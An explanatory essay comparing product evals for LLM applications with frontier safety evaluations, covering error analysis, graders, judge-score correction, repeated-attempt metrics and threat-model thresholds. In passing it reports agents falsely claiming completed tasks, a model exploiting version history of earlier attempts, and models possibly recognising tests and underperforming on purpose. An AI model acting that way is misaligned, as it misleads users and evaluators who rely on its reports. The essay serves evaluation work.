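# Product evals for LLM applications and frontier safety evaluation: substitutes or complements?

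## What are product evals and frontier safety evaluations?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns patterns from a very large body of text and generates new text in response to an input. A few companies train the most capable general models, known as frontier models. Many more build products on them, such as support chatbots, coding assistants and tools that draft clinical reports. Both groups test what they make and call the tests "evaluations", or "evals" for short.

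A company with a support chatbot runs product evals to check whether the chatbot handles customers' requests properly. The developer of a frontier model, sometimes with a government institute or an outside specialist, runs frontier safety evaluations to test whether the model could cause severe harm or help someone cause it, for instance through a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Whether either practice can replace the other depends first on what each one tests.

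### The model and the application around it

Almost all users use a model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model, which processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and connections to other software. Similarly, an LLM application is the whole product that a person uses.

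An online shop might have a customer-service agent that can cancel orders. An agent here is an LLM with software tools that let it act as well as write. The shop probably pays another company for access to the model rather than training its own. The shop's engineers write a system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. They add retrieval, a search step that finds relevant documents, such as the returns policy, and places them in the model's input. They give the model tools, including ones that look up and cancel orders, and they may add filters that block certain inputs or outputs. Ordinary code connects these parts, checks who has logged in, passes the tools' results back to the model and controls what appears on the screen. A fault in any part can spoil the result. If the lookup tool returns last month's purchase, even an excellent model may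 well cancel the wrong order.

The parts around the model also change how safe the product is. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Singapore's government technology agency tests chatbots, cites earlier findings that further training on harmless data, adding retrieval, and small changes to the system prompt can each make a model less safe. Filters can make a product safer, but they can also mislead a tester. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for measuring dangerous capabilities, separates requests that the model refused from requests that the software in front of it silently dropped. In tests of 12 commercial models, silent drops ran as high as 78.6 per cent, and the filtering changed the ranking of models by expected harm. A tester who counted every unanswered request as a refusal would overestimate how often the model itself refuses, and an attacker who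 reached the same model by another route might have far fewer requests blocked.

### Product evals and model benchmarks

A product eval tests whether a specific LLM application, with its prompts, data, tools and code, does what its builders want. *What are AI Evals?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025), a guide for product teams, gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. It proposes checking whether the agent selected the correct order and whether it waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer that the order was cancelled. Each eval covers one behaviour, so most products need several.

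The second check matters because an LLM can say it has completed a task when it hasn't. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from the developer of the Claude models, uses the example of a flight-booking agent. The transcript (the full record of one run) may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) applies the same idea to an enterprise support agent. Its test bed runs on synthetic events and a frozen copy of the system's state. It records the actions the agent requested, the resulting changes, any missing steps and any claims of success that the record does not support.

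A public model benchmark, unlike a product eval, is a shared set of tasks for comparing general-purpose models. Husain and Shankar name GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, MMLU, which spans many academic subjects, and Terminal-Bench, which has agents carry out complex work on a command line. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and a product team can use them to pick a promising model to start from. The scores give the shop little information about how a model would handle cancellations, because no benchmark has access to the shop's order system.

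Product teams mostly want a result they can act on. In *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of practitioners who evaluate LLM products, participants described using evals to adjust prompts, compare models before a switch, and weigh changes in training or architecture. The stakes are sometimes high, as with clinical reports, where one participant pointed out that a single wrong word can negate the rest of the report.

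### Frontier safety evaluation

A frontier safety evaluation tests whether a highly capable general model could cause severe harm, or help someone cause it. In its issue brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes these tests from commercially focused ones, which typically measure performance.

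"Severe" harm can be quantified. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company's own policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets a far higher threshold of death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A mishandled refund falls far below both thresholds.

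In frontier safety evaluation, a dangerous-capability evaluation measures what harmful things a model can do when testers push it to its best performance. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do unprompted, such as deceiving a user or exceeding its permissions. To assess misuse, evaluators may also run what the Frontier Model Forum calls an uplift study, in which one group of people works on a risky task with the model and a control group works with, for example, web search alone. The gap between the groups' results indicates how much the model adds. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between whether a model is capable and whether it is useful to a malicious actor.

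The shop can directly test the outcome it cares about by checking in a test database whether its agent cancelled the order. Frontier safety evaluators can't ethically carry out a biological attack to see whether a model helped. As CSET stresses, they instead measure proxies, such as whether the model gives accurate laboratory information or shortens the time someone needs to draw up a plan. They must then argue for what the proxy results imply about the actual danger.

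Frontier safety evaluations also use benchmarks. Some consist of questions about hazardous biology or chemistry, and evaluators compare models on them just as they would on a mathematics benchmark. A test is a frontier safety evaluation because of the harm it is meant to assess and the decision that follows from its results, not because of its format alone.

### The two practices compared

| | Product eval | Frontier safety evaluation |
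|---|---|---|
| Object tested | One application: model, system prompt, retrieval, tools, filters and code | A general model, usually with tools and supporting software that bring out its ability; sometimes the deployed system |
| Who runs the test | The product team, often with experts in the subject | The model's developer, outside evaluators, government institutes |
| Decision served | Whether to ship a change, rewrite a prompt or switch models | Whether to release a model, restrict it or add safeguards first |
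| Failure feared | A wrong order cancelled, a false confirmation, bad advice | Mass casualties, large-scale cyberattacks, people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model |
| Inputs used | Realistic requests, many from records of real use, with some hostile ones | Tasks that follow from a threat model (a stated account of who could cause which harm, and how), plus expert attempts to break the safeguards |
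| Safeguards on or off | On, as the customer meets them | Off or reduced when measuring capability; on when testing the safeguards |
| What counts as passing | A score that the team sets, often close to 100% on core tasks | Evidence that the model stays below a threshold fixed in advance, or that safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable |

Several of these cells simplify the practice. The contrast between model and application is a fair summary of what each practice is meant to assess, but the test environment contains more than the model, because testers cannot measure a model's ability to act without putting some software around it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that results may depend substantially on the system's configuration and the test set-up, and asks evaluators to document both. European rules do make the distinction. EU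 law requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risk, as CSET explains, and the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to those providers and "not AI systems".

Who runs an evaluation affects how much they can learn from it. Frontier developers increasingly rely on outsiders to assess dangerous capabilities before release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that these outsiders often have limited access to the model, little information about it and little time. A product team, by contrast, can inspect every prompt and log in its own application, but it may know very little about the third-party model it uses.

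The row on passing is easy to misread, because a high score is good news in a product suite but means in a dangerous-capability evaluation that the model did well at something harmful. For product suites, Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations*, a guide from Google's browser team, advises developers to expect a 100 per cent pass rate on core scenarios and to stop and fix whatever fails. OpenAI uses "passing" in the dangerous-capability sense when it writes that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Crossing a threshold does not always block a release either. OpenAI's rule is to hold a model back if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, unless further safeguards reduce it enough.

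Application-level safety testing has features of both product evals and frontier safety evaluations. Goh and colleagues tested two public-facing chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder ones, which they made by applying attack templates to the basic set. They looked for undesirable content, unqualified specialist advice (medical or legal, for example) and political statements that a government chatbot should not make. They assumed the attacker was an average or reasonably knowledgeable user. They recommend concentrating on concrete, present-day harms and consider existential risk too abstract to guide this kind of work. Although such a test is about safety, it is still a product eval because it judges one application by what the organisation responsible for it will accept.

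### Two meanings of "capability eval"

"Capability eval" can mean nearly opposite things in the two communities. For a product team, it is a hard quality test. Anthropic describes it as a way to answer "What can this agent do well?" and recommends tasks that the agent mostly fails at first, so that the team has something to improve. Once the agent passes reliably, the tasks can move into a regression suite, where the pass rate should stay near 100 per cent and a drop can show that a change has broken something. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "capability" in a similarly benign way. Its glossary for pilot tests of a meal planner, a travel guide and a chatbot meant to avoid television spoilers defines the word as the expected functionality of an application.

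Frontier evaluators often use capability evals to test for danger. The Frontier Model Forum describes "maximal capability evaluations", which seek the upper limit of a potentially harmful ability before safeguards are applied. *FUSE* defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to advance an adversary along a path to misuse, where the adversary can only send inputs and read outputs. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (2024) uses a definition broad enough for both product evals and frontier safety evaluations, in which capability evaluation covers planned, unplanned, emerging and dangerous capabilities.

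A rise in score from 20 to 80 per cent is good news for a product team if the tasks are refunds, but if they are steps in an attack on a power grid, the developer may need new safeguards before giving outsiders access. Both kinds of evaluation can test the same skill. Finding flaws in software, for example, is useful both in a code-review product and to an intruder, so you can't tell from the skill alone which kind of evaluation it is. The term "dangerous-capability evaluation" at least makes clear when a test is a frontier safety evaluation.

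### What "substitute" and "complement" would mean

Arguments about whether one kind of test can replace another easily go wrong when nobody says what decision each test is meant to inform. A workable definition is that evaluation A substitutes for evaluation B if A's result would justify the decision B is used to make.

Under this definition, A and B can be substitutes even if they measure different things. If scores on customer support and scores on weapons tasks always moved together, and evaluators knew how, the harmless test could in principle replace the dangerous one. But the evidence must be strong enough for the decision, given the consequences of a mistake. A correlation that is good enough for choosing between two prompts may be much too weak for deciding whether to release a model without extra protection.

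Two tests are complements if some decision needs both results, because each supplies evidence that the other lacks. If a company tests its chatbot's grammar and its payment system in the same week, but no decision draws on both results, the tests are not complements. Goh and colleagues write that they intend their application-level tests to "complement, not replace" the evaluations of frontier developers, partly out of concern that the burden of testing might otherwise shift away from those developers. This states their intent, but showing that some decision needs both results requires a separate argument.

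Either kind of evaluation might be proposed as a substitute for the other. A developer whose model performs very well in thousands of products might ask whether it still needs to test if the model would help someone make weapons. A shop that uses another company's model, which came with a reassuring safety report, might ask whether it still needs to test how the model handles cancellations. The two decisions rest on different evidence, and answering one would not settle the other.

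A product team and a safety team can run the same software and read transcripts in the same way, yet get results that justify entirely different decisions. Goh and colleagues list Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, among the programs that can test a chatbot through its interface. Anthropic has a second LLM play the user both when it tests conversational products and when it probes how its models behave in long adversarial conversations.

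## How does a product team build an eval suite, and what does its score show?

Suppose the online shop's support agent, which can cancel orders and issue refunds, has been live for a month with no tests beyond the engineers' own trials, and customers have begun to complain. Husain and Shankar's *AI Evals*, a set of answers based on teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends starting from the transcripts of what the agent did. It advises against buying a ready-made "helpfulness" metric, because generic scores measure abstract qualities that may have little to do with refunds. It also advises against trying to write tests for everything that might go wrong, because an LLM can fail in too many ways for anyone to list beforehand.

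### Reading transcripts before writing tests

Error analysis means reading transcripts, noting what went wrong, and sorting and counting the failures before writing any tests. The shop first needs someone to decide what counts as good service, perhaps its head of customer support. Husain and Shankar call this person a "benevolent dictator" and think most small and medium-sized companies need only one. Larger companies may need several reviewers, who should label the same examples separately and then discuss where they disagree.

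The expert reads each transcript alongside the order records and writes a free-form note on the first thing that went wrong, because later errors often follow from it. An agent that looked up the wrong order, for example, will probably also quote the wrong price and refund the wrong amount. The notes also cover faults unrelated to the model, such as a shipping message that lacks a tracking link because nobody built that feature. The expert leaves diagnosing the causes for later.

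Reviewers work without a scoring rubric at this stage. Husain (2026) calls writing one before looking at any data a common mistake in *Automating Error Analysis*. Reviewers with a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it, and their idea of good service changes as they read. For example, a support agent might follow policy by passing refund requests to a human, and the reviewer might notice how much this frustrates customers only after reading several conversations.

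After about 30 transcripts, the expert sorts the notes into categories and counts the notes in each. An LLM can help at this stage by proposing groupings and searching the remaining transcripts for similar cases. Using one earlier could bias the expert's judgement. Its groupings still need checking, because it may put "app crashes after login" with "login takes too long", even though the two problems need different fixes. The expert keeps reading until new transcripts reveal no new kinds of failure. Husain and Shankar suggest a pool of at least roughly 100 varied transcripts.

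Choosing transcripts for variety, or for signs of trouble, helps a team find failures, but estimating how common those failures are requires a random sample. Random transcripts also help the team discover new kinds of failure, since a search based on known failures mostly turns up more of the same. A team with no customers yet can generate synthetic requests by combining, say, the type of problem, the customer's mood and whether the issue is new. These requests can expose failures early, but they don't show how often real customers would meet them.

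### From a failure to a test

Suppose the shop's 100 transcripts contain 12 false announcements of refunds that the payment system had rejected, nine refunds outside the policy, seven curt replies to upset customers and two refunds on somebody else's order. The team should write tests for the false announcements because they are frequent and for the wrong-customer refunds because they are costly. It may not need a test for curt replies yet. If the system prompt never mentions tone, the team should add a sentence about it and check whether the curt replies continue. Husain and Shankar reserve automated tests mainly for failures that persist after the obvious fix.

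Anthropic's January 2026 guide recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. A small suite can detect the effects of early changes to an agent because they tend to be large, but teams often delay because they think they need hundreds of tasks. A mature agent needs a larger or harder suite. With 50 tasks and a pass rate near 80 per cent, the standard error is almost six percentage points, so a three-point improvement could easily be chance.

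The two guides disagree about whether to write tests before building a feature. Anthropic recommends it, partly because it builds some features around what it expects models to be able to do in a few months, and a suite with a low score makes it obvious when a new model can do it. Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no", arguing that teams waste effort on failures they only imagined. They make an exception for constraints that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor. The shop could reasonably write a test for its refund limit on the first day and leave most of the others until it has transcripts.

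Each test needs a starting state for the database, a customer's request and a definition of success. A second LLM often plays the customer. The team resets everything between attempts because anything left over from an earlier one can distort the result. Anthropic found Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history of earlier attempts. Two experts who judge the same run independently should reach the same verdict. The team should also keep a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove the task is possible.

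Skipping these checks can distort the score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 per cent on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can reproduce published research. An Anthropic researcher then found ambiguous tasks, results that nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…". After the researcher's team fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive software set-up, the score rose to 95 per cent.

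The suite also has to include cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it shouldn't. If every task involved a customer who deserved a refund, an agent that refunded everybody could get a perfect score. Anthropic faced this problem with web search in its chat product. Its team needed questions that call for a search, such as today's weather, and questions that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. Getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the eval.

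### Choosing a grader

A grader can be code, an LLM judge or a person. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. An LLM judge can assess tone or the clarity of an explanation, though it may give different verdicts on the same text and needs checking against human labels. People set the standard for the other two and are too slow and expensive to grade every run. The shop might divide the work like this:

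| Failure | Grader | A run passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Refund announced but never made | Code | The database holds one new refund, for the right order and amount |
| Refund outside the policy | Code | The database holds no refund for an ineligible order |
| Refund without the customer's consent | LLM judge, reading the transcript | The customer agreed before the agent called the refund tool |
| Curt reply to an upset customer | LLM judge | The reply acknowledges the problem and explains what happens next |
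| Case that the policy doesn't clearly cover | Human | The support expert accepts the result |

Simple code can test for many kinds of failure. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) describes Lucy, an assistant for estate agents made by the company Rechat. One test told Lucy to create a contact and then asked for that contact's details. If the customer database didn't return exactly one match, either the creation or the lookup had failed. Another test searched every reply for internal record numbers, which users should never see. Rechat had hundreds of such tests and added more as new failures appeared.

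The database check comes first in the shop's table because an agent's own account of its work is weak evidence of what it did. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 business tasks, including retail refunds, hotel bookings and insurance claims, with an LLM playing the customer. Code compared the records after each run with the correct ones and failed any run with a wrong, missing or extra change. Many failed runs had ended cleanly after the agent made valid tool calls that altered the records. A grader that checked only for a plausible reply or only for a well-formed call would have passed many of them.

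Outcome checks also let the agent complete the task in its own way. Anthropic warns against requiring an exact sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee.

Still, an agent can reach the right final state while breaking the rules. *τ-bench*, a benchmark of retail and airline support by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), compares the database at the end of a conversation with a single correct version and checks that the agent gave the customer any information they needed. The paper acknowledges that an agent could pass even if it broke the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The shop's consent test checks for this. A grader can also fail an agent that serves the customer well. On a flight-booking task in the benchmark's successor, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy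 that gave the customer a better result than the expected one, and the grader failed it. A person would have to read the transcript to judge whether a real airline would have been pleased.

### Checking an LLM judge and correcting its score

An LLM judge can be wrong, so the team has to test it too. Husain and Shankar recommend using a separate judge for each type of failure. They also recommend that each judge give a pass or fail, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 on a rating scale. Anthropic suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence.

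For each judge, the expert labels 100 to 200 outputs. The team sets aside 10 to 20 per cent of them as possible examples for the judge's prompt and divides the rest roughly equally between a development set and a test set. It rewrites the prompt until the judge agrees well enough with the expert on the development set, then measures that agreement once on the test set. Without a separate test set, the team could tune the prompt to the quirks of a few dozen examples and mistake the result for a good judge.

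Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs it labels good, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs it labels bad. (Husain and Shankar treat a failure as the "positive" case, so their TPR is the TNR here.) The overall rate of agreement with the expert can mislead. If 94 of 100 replies are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 94 per cent of the time but catches no failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns about this kind of judge, and Husain advises against using raw agreement when the split between good and bad outputs is very uneven.

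With both rates, the team can correct the judge's score. The judge passes a share TPR of the good outputs and, by mistake, a share 1 − TNR of the bad ones. The observed pass rate is therefore:

observed = true × TPR + (1 − true) × (1 − TNR)

Solving for the true pass rate gives:

true pass rate = (observed + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the screening test is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

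If the shop's tone judge has a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.80, and it passes 86 per cent of replies, the true pass rate is (0.86 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.66 / 0.70, or about 0.94. Out of 1,000 replies, about 943 would then be good. The judge would pass about 849 of those and 11 of the 57 bad ones, a total of 860, which matches the 86 per cent pass rate.

The raw score was too low here because the judge wrongly failed many more good replies than it wrongly passed bad ones. If a worse agent gave good replies only 40 per cent of the time, the same judge would pass 48 per cent of its replies, and the score would be too high. The two errors cancel when two-thirds of replies are good. The score would be too high below that point and too low above it, so it would understate an improvement from a poor agent to a good one.

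The corrected figure of 0.94 is also much less precise than it looks. If the judge graded 1,000 replies and the team estimated TPR and TNR from 50 good and 50 bad examples, the 95 per cent confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 0.85 to 1. Nearly all of its width comes from the small number of human labels, so adding more of them would narrow it, while running the judge on another 100,000 replies would barely help. When most outputs pass, labels on good outputs help most, and by Lee and colleagues' rule the shop should label roughly four good replies for every bad one.

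If the shop only wants this month's pass rate, it may do better without the judge. If an expert labelled 100 randomly chosen replies and found 94 good ones, the estimate would have a margin of error of about five points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and found that using human labels to grade directly was more precise than using them to correct any of the judges. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, a corrected judge could be more precise. A judge is more clearly worthwhile when a team wants to grade every new version overnight, or thousands of live conversations.

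That kind of reuse is safe only while the judge's TPR and TNR stay the same, though the share of good replies can change from batch to batch. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the formula's denominator, TPR + TNR − 1, was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. A smaller denominator magnifies any mistake in the rates. A biology comparison that applied one set of error rates to both models ranked the better model below the other, with high apparent confidence. If the shop changes its model, it should label some of the new model's replies before it trusts the old correction.

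### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An LLM chooses its words with some randomness, so the same agent may handle a request correctly on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the probability of at least one success in k tries, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds 75 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, then for k = 3:

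- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent
- pass^3 = 0.75³, or about 42 per cent

Pass@k suits tasks where someone can pick out the good attempt, as when a programmer runs several versions of a function and keeps the one that works. The shop cares more about pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced for customer service, because a customer whose refund failed isn't helped by the fact that two other attempts would have worked.

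To estimate these figures, a team runs each task n times, counts the successes, c, and calculates the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. That share is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 3, it is 20 / 56, or 36 per cent. The team then averages over all tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, adds that the result is a forecast only if the attempts are independent and the set-up does not change.

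The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In one *Bank-World* setting, a Gemini model completed 19 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts (pass@8), while an Opus model completed 17. But Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts (pass^8), and Gemini completed none. A bank would probably prefer Opus for those six tasks and neither model for the rest.

An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. In tests by Li and colleagues, who ran each task 20 times, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5 per cent of attempts. If every task had that same success rate, the chance of 20 successes in a row would be about 0.03 per cent. The model actually passed 47.5 per cent of tasks all 20 times (pass^20), so its failures were concentrated in the rest. Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, succeeded on 51.7 per cent of attempts. It passed 89 per cent of tasks at least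 once (pass@20) but only 11 per cent every time, so its failures were spread across most of the tasks. A product team can read the transcripts from the tasks Opus 5 failed, but failures as widespread as Qwen's suggest a general lack of reliability, which is harder to fix one prompt at a time.

A single run shows none of this, yet *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers on agents report only pass@1, too often from one run.

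### Running the suite and sampling live use

The shop reruns its tests whenever it edits the prompt, changes a tool or considers another model. It keeps the regression tests, which should pass nearly always, separate from the hard quality tests, which the agent still often fails. A combined score would be hard to interpret, because progress on complicated exchanges could offset a new failure in a basic refund. Husain and Shankar warn that a team passing everything probably isn't challenging its system, and suggest that 70 per cent may be more informative. That figure suits the hard set, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's near-perfect target for regression tests. According to Husain, the acceptable pass rate for any set is a product decision about which failures the company will tolerate.

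Hard tests get easier as models improve. Qodo, a start-up that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't show the model's gains on longer tasks, so it had to develop new ones. The shop's team will also need to write harder tests as its current hard ones move into the regression set.

How often a team should run a test depends on how much it costs to run and how much damage it could prevent. A database check costs almost nothing, so it can run on every change even if it always passes. Husain and Shankar would drop or rarely run an expensive judge that checks a minor formatting preference. They would run an expensive judge that checks for leaks of confidential information from a legal assistant before each release, even if it had never caught one, because a single leak could do so much harm.

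Customers will still do things that no test includes, so the shop samples live conversations and grades them afterwards. It relies more on LLM judges for this because nobody has written down the correct answers in advance. Husain and Shankar suggest reading 10 to 20 unusual transcripts a week and repeating the error analysis on at least 100 fresh ones after any major change, with typical cycles of two to four weeks. The shop then turns new failures into regression tests. Teams with mature products may also run A/B tests, which compare two versions on real customers but can mislead in other ways.

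### What the score supports

Suppose the shop now reports that its agent passes 94 per cent of its refund tests. This score describes one application, and it may no longer hold once the team changes the model, the prompt or the refund tool. It also applies only to requests like those in the sample. For example, tests based on October's customers may contain few of the gift returns that arrive after Christmas. The score also covers only failures that somebody has named and built a grader for.

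The last limit can matter a great deal. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 test conversations, but an analyst who read the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. Across the wider project, reviewers found problems such as phantom items in the cart and customers who said "confirm" but got no order.

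The LLM judge had recorded much of this in its notes. For 125 of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug, and 114 of those notes described trouble with the cart or the confirmation step. But its scoring criteria covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The gate did not use those scores anyway. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a hard-coded rule.

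The correction formula can't fix a result like that. If the shop's judge, with its TPR of 0.90 and TNR of 0.80, passed every reply, the formula would give a true pass rate of 114 per cent, which is impossible. Either the judge no longer behaves as it did on the labelled examples, or the relevant failures never reach it. Zhang and colleagues point out that when a gate reports no failures, only independent human review can show how many there really are.

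These percentages may not carry over to other products, because the study covered one agent, its generated conversations overrepresented difficult cases, and a single analyst reviewed the batch of 100. Human readers also miss defects. When two annotators separately read 80 of the project's conversations, one marked 15 as defective and the other marked nine, and they agreed on only eight.

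## How do evaluators decide whether a frontier model is dangerous?

The online shop could write tests for the failures it found in a month of transcripts. Frontier safety evaluators mostly can't do this, because the failures they fear are rare or have never happened, and they want to prevent the first one. Instead, they start from a threat model, which states who could cause which harm with a model's help, and by which steps. They use it to decide where to set the threshold, which tasks to use, how hard to push the model and whose performance to compare it with.

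### Threat models and thresholds

In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum describes how developers build a threat model. They choose a broad area, such as biological weapons, and work with specialists on scenarios of how the harm could happen. The specialists draw on past cases and on forecasts of what models will be able to do.

A useful scenario describes the attacker as well as the attack. An earlier brief from the Frontier Model Forum mentions someone who abuses a developer's API (the interface through which other software uses the model) and someone who has stolen the model's weights but has little computing power for further training. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who has them can run the model without the developer's filters. The API user has to get past those filters, so the same model can be acceptable in one scenario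 and dangerous in the other.

The developer then sets a threshold, usually in a published safety framework such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a reader's notes on the policy, gives the wording of CB-1, and *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas' third-party record of changes to the policy, summarises CB-2. OpenAI restates its threshold for "Critical" cyber capability in *Path to Astra* (2026).

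| Threshold | What a model must be able to do to cross it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Take the place of world-leading specialists in developing a novel weapon from start to finish |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human help; or plan and carry out a novel attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal |

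CB-1 is about amateurs and known weapons, while CB-2 is about replacing the best experts. CSET describes a similar distinction in uplift studies, between making misuse easier and increasing the maximum harm it can cause.

Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. According to ConductAtlas, an earlier version of CB-2 concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic calls the new version a clarification. But a model that greatly speeds up a competent team without replacing its specialists could plausibly cross the older line and stay below the newer one. In June 2026, in its system card for *Claude Fable 5* and the closely related Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not reached CB-2, though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for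 previous models". (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

### Tasks that stand for steps of the threat

Evaluators can't directly score a model on words like "significantly" or "many", so they need tasks to test it on. The approach that takes the least work is a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with one the developer has already judged. Anthropic (2026) used this approach for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October. It ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk, without experts or human participants, because Haiku was less capable than the company's leading models. Haiku scored below Claude Opus 5 on all four tests related to CB-1. Because more capable models hadn't reached CB-2, Anthropic concluded that Haiku hadn't either.

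This reasoning depends on the earlier verdicts being right and on general ability predicting dangerous abilities, which it usually does. One exception was part of a test about RNA sequences, where Haiku did better than both Opus 5 and the more capable Mythos 5.1, although Haiku struggled to use its predictions.

For a model closer to a threshold, evaluators can run a bottleneck assessment, which tests whether the model can supply an ability that experts think attackers need and lack. If most amateurs would fail for lack of hands-on laboratory skill, a high score on textbook questions is weak evidence of danger, and evaluators would want to know whether the model can make up for the missing skill. A low score on the assessment is reassuring only if the experts have chosen the right bottleneck.

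A threat simulation depends less on that choice. A model, or a person using one, carries out a long stretch of the scenario in a safe setting. The Frontier Model Forum suggests simulations for models with no identifiable bottleneck left, though it notes that the two methods are often hard to tell apart.

Cyber evaluators use both short tasks and long simulations. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", so code can check whether it succeeded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran such challenges on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. But these challenges test skills one at a time, whereas a real attack may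 need dozens of steps across many machines.

### Why evaluators seek the model's best performance

Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability. It can include writing better prompts, giving the model tools, training it further on the task, and allowing it more time or attempts.

If evaluators use only a single plain prompt, their result might be out of date within weeks. Attackers will look for the best method, and they can share it once they find it. People also keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and a developer can't recall stolen weights.

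For the same reason, they often switch the safeguards off. A model that refuses to answer a question may still answer it if prompted differently. Anthropic ran its threshold tests on Claude Opus 5.5 without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. The threat model still limits what evaluators can fairly assume about an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum advises against assuming unlimited resources, since almost any model might look dangerous under that assumption.

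A model's result can depend on how much text it may process on a task. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) describes a set of short cyber tasks, each with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words). AISI chose this low limit so that it could compare models over time, and says the limit understates what they can do. Under the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt.

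Showing that a model cannot do a task is harder than showing that it can. One genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the test conditions. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the prompt was poor, a tool was broken, the budget was too small or the model refused. The model may also have recognised the test and deliberately underperformed. Before concluding that the model lacks the ability, evaluators have to show that all of these other explanations are unlikely.

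Evaluators also have to allow for luck. If a model fails ten times in ten independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so pass@k matters more here than the shop's pass^k. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

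### A simulated attack on a company network

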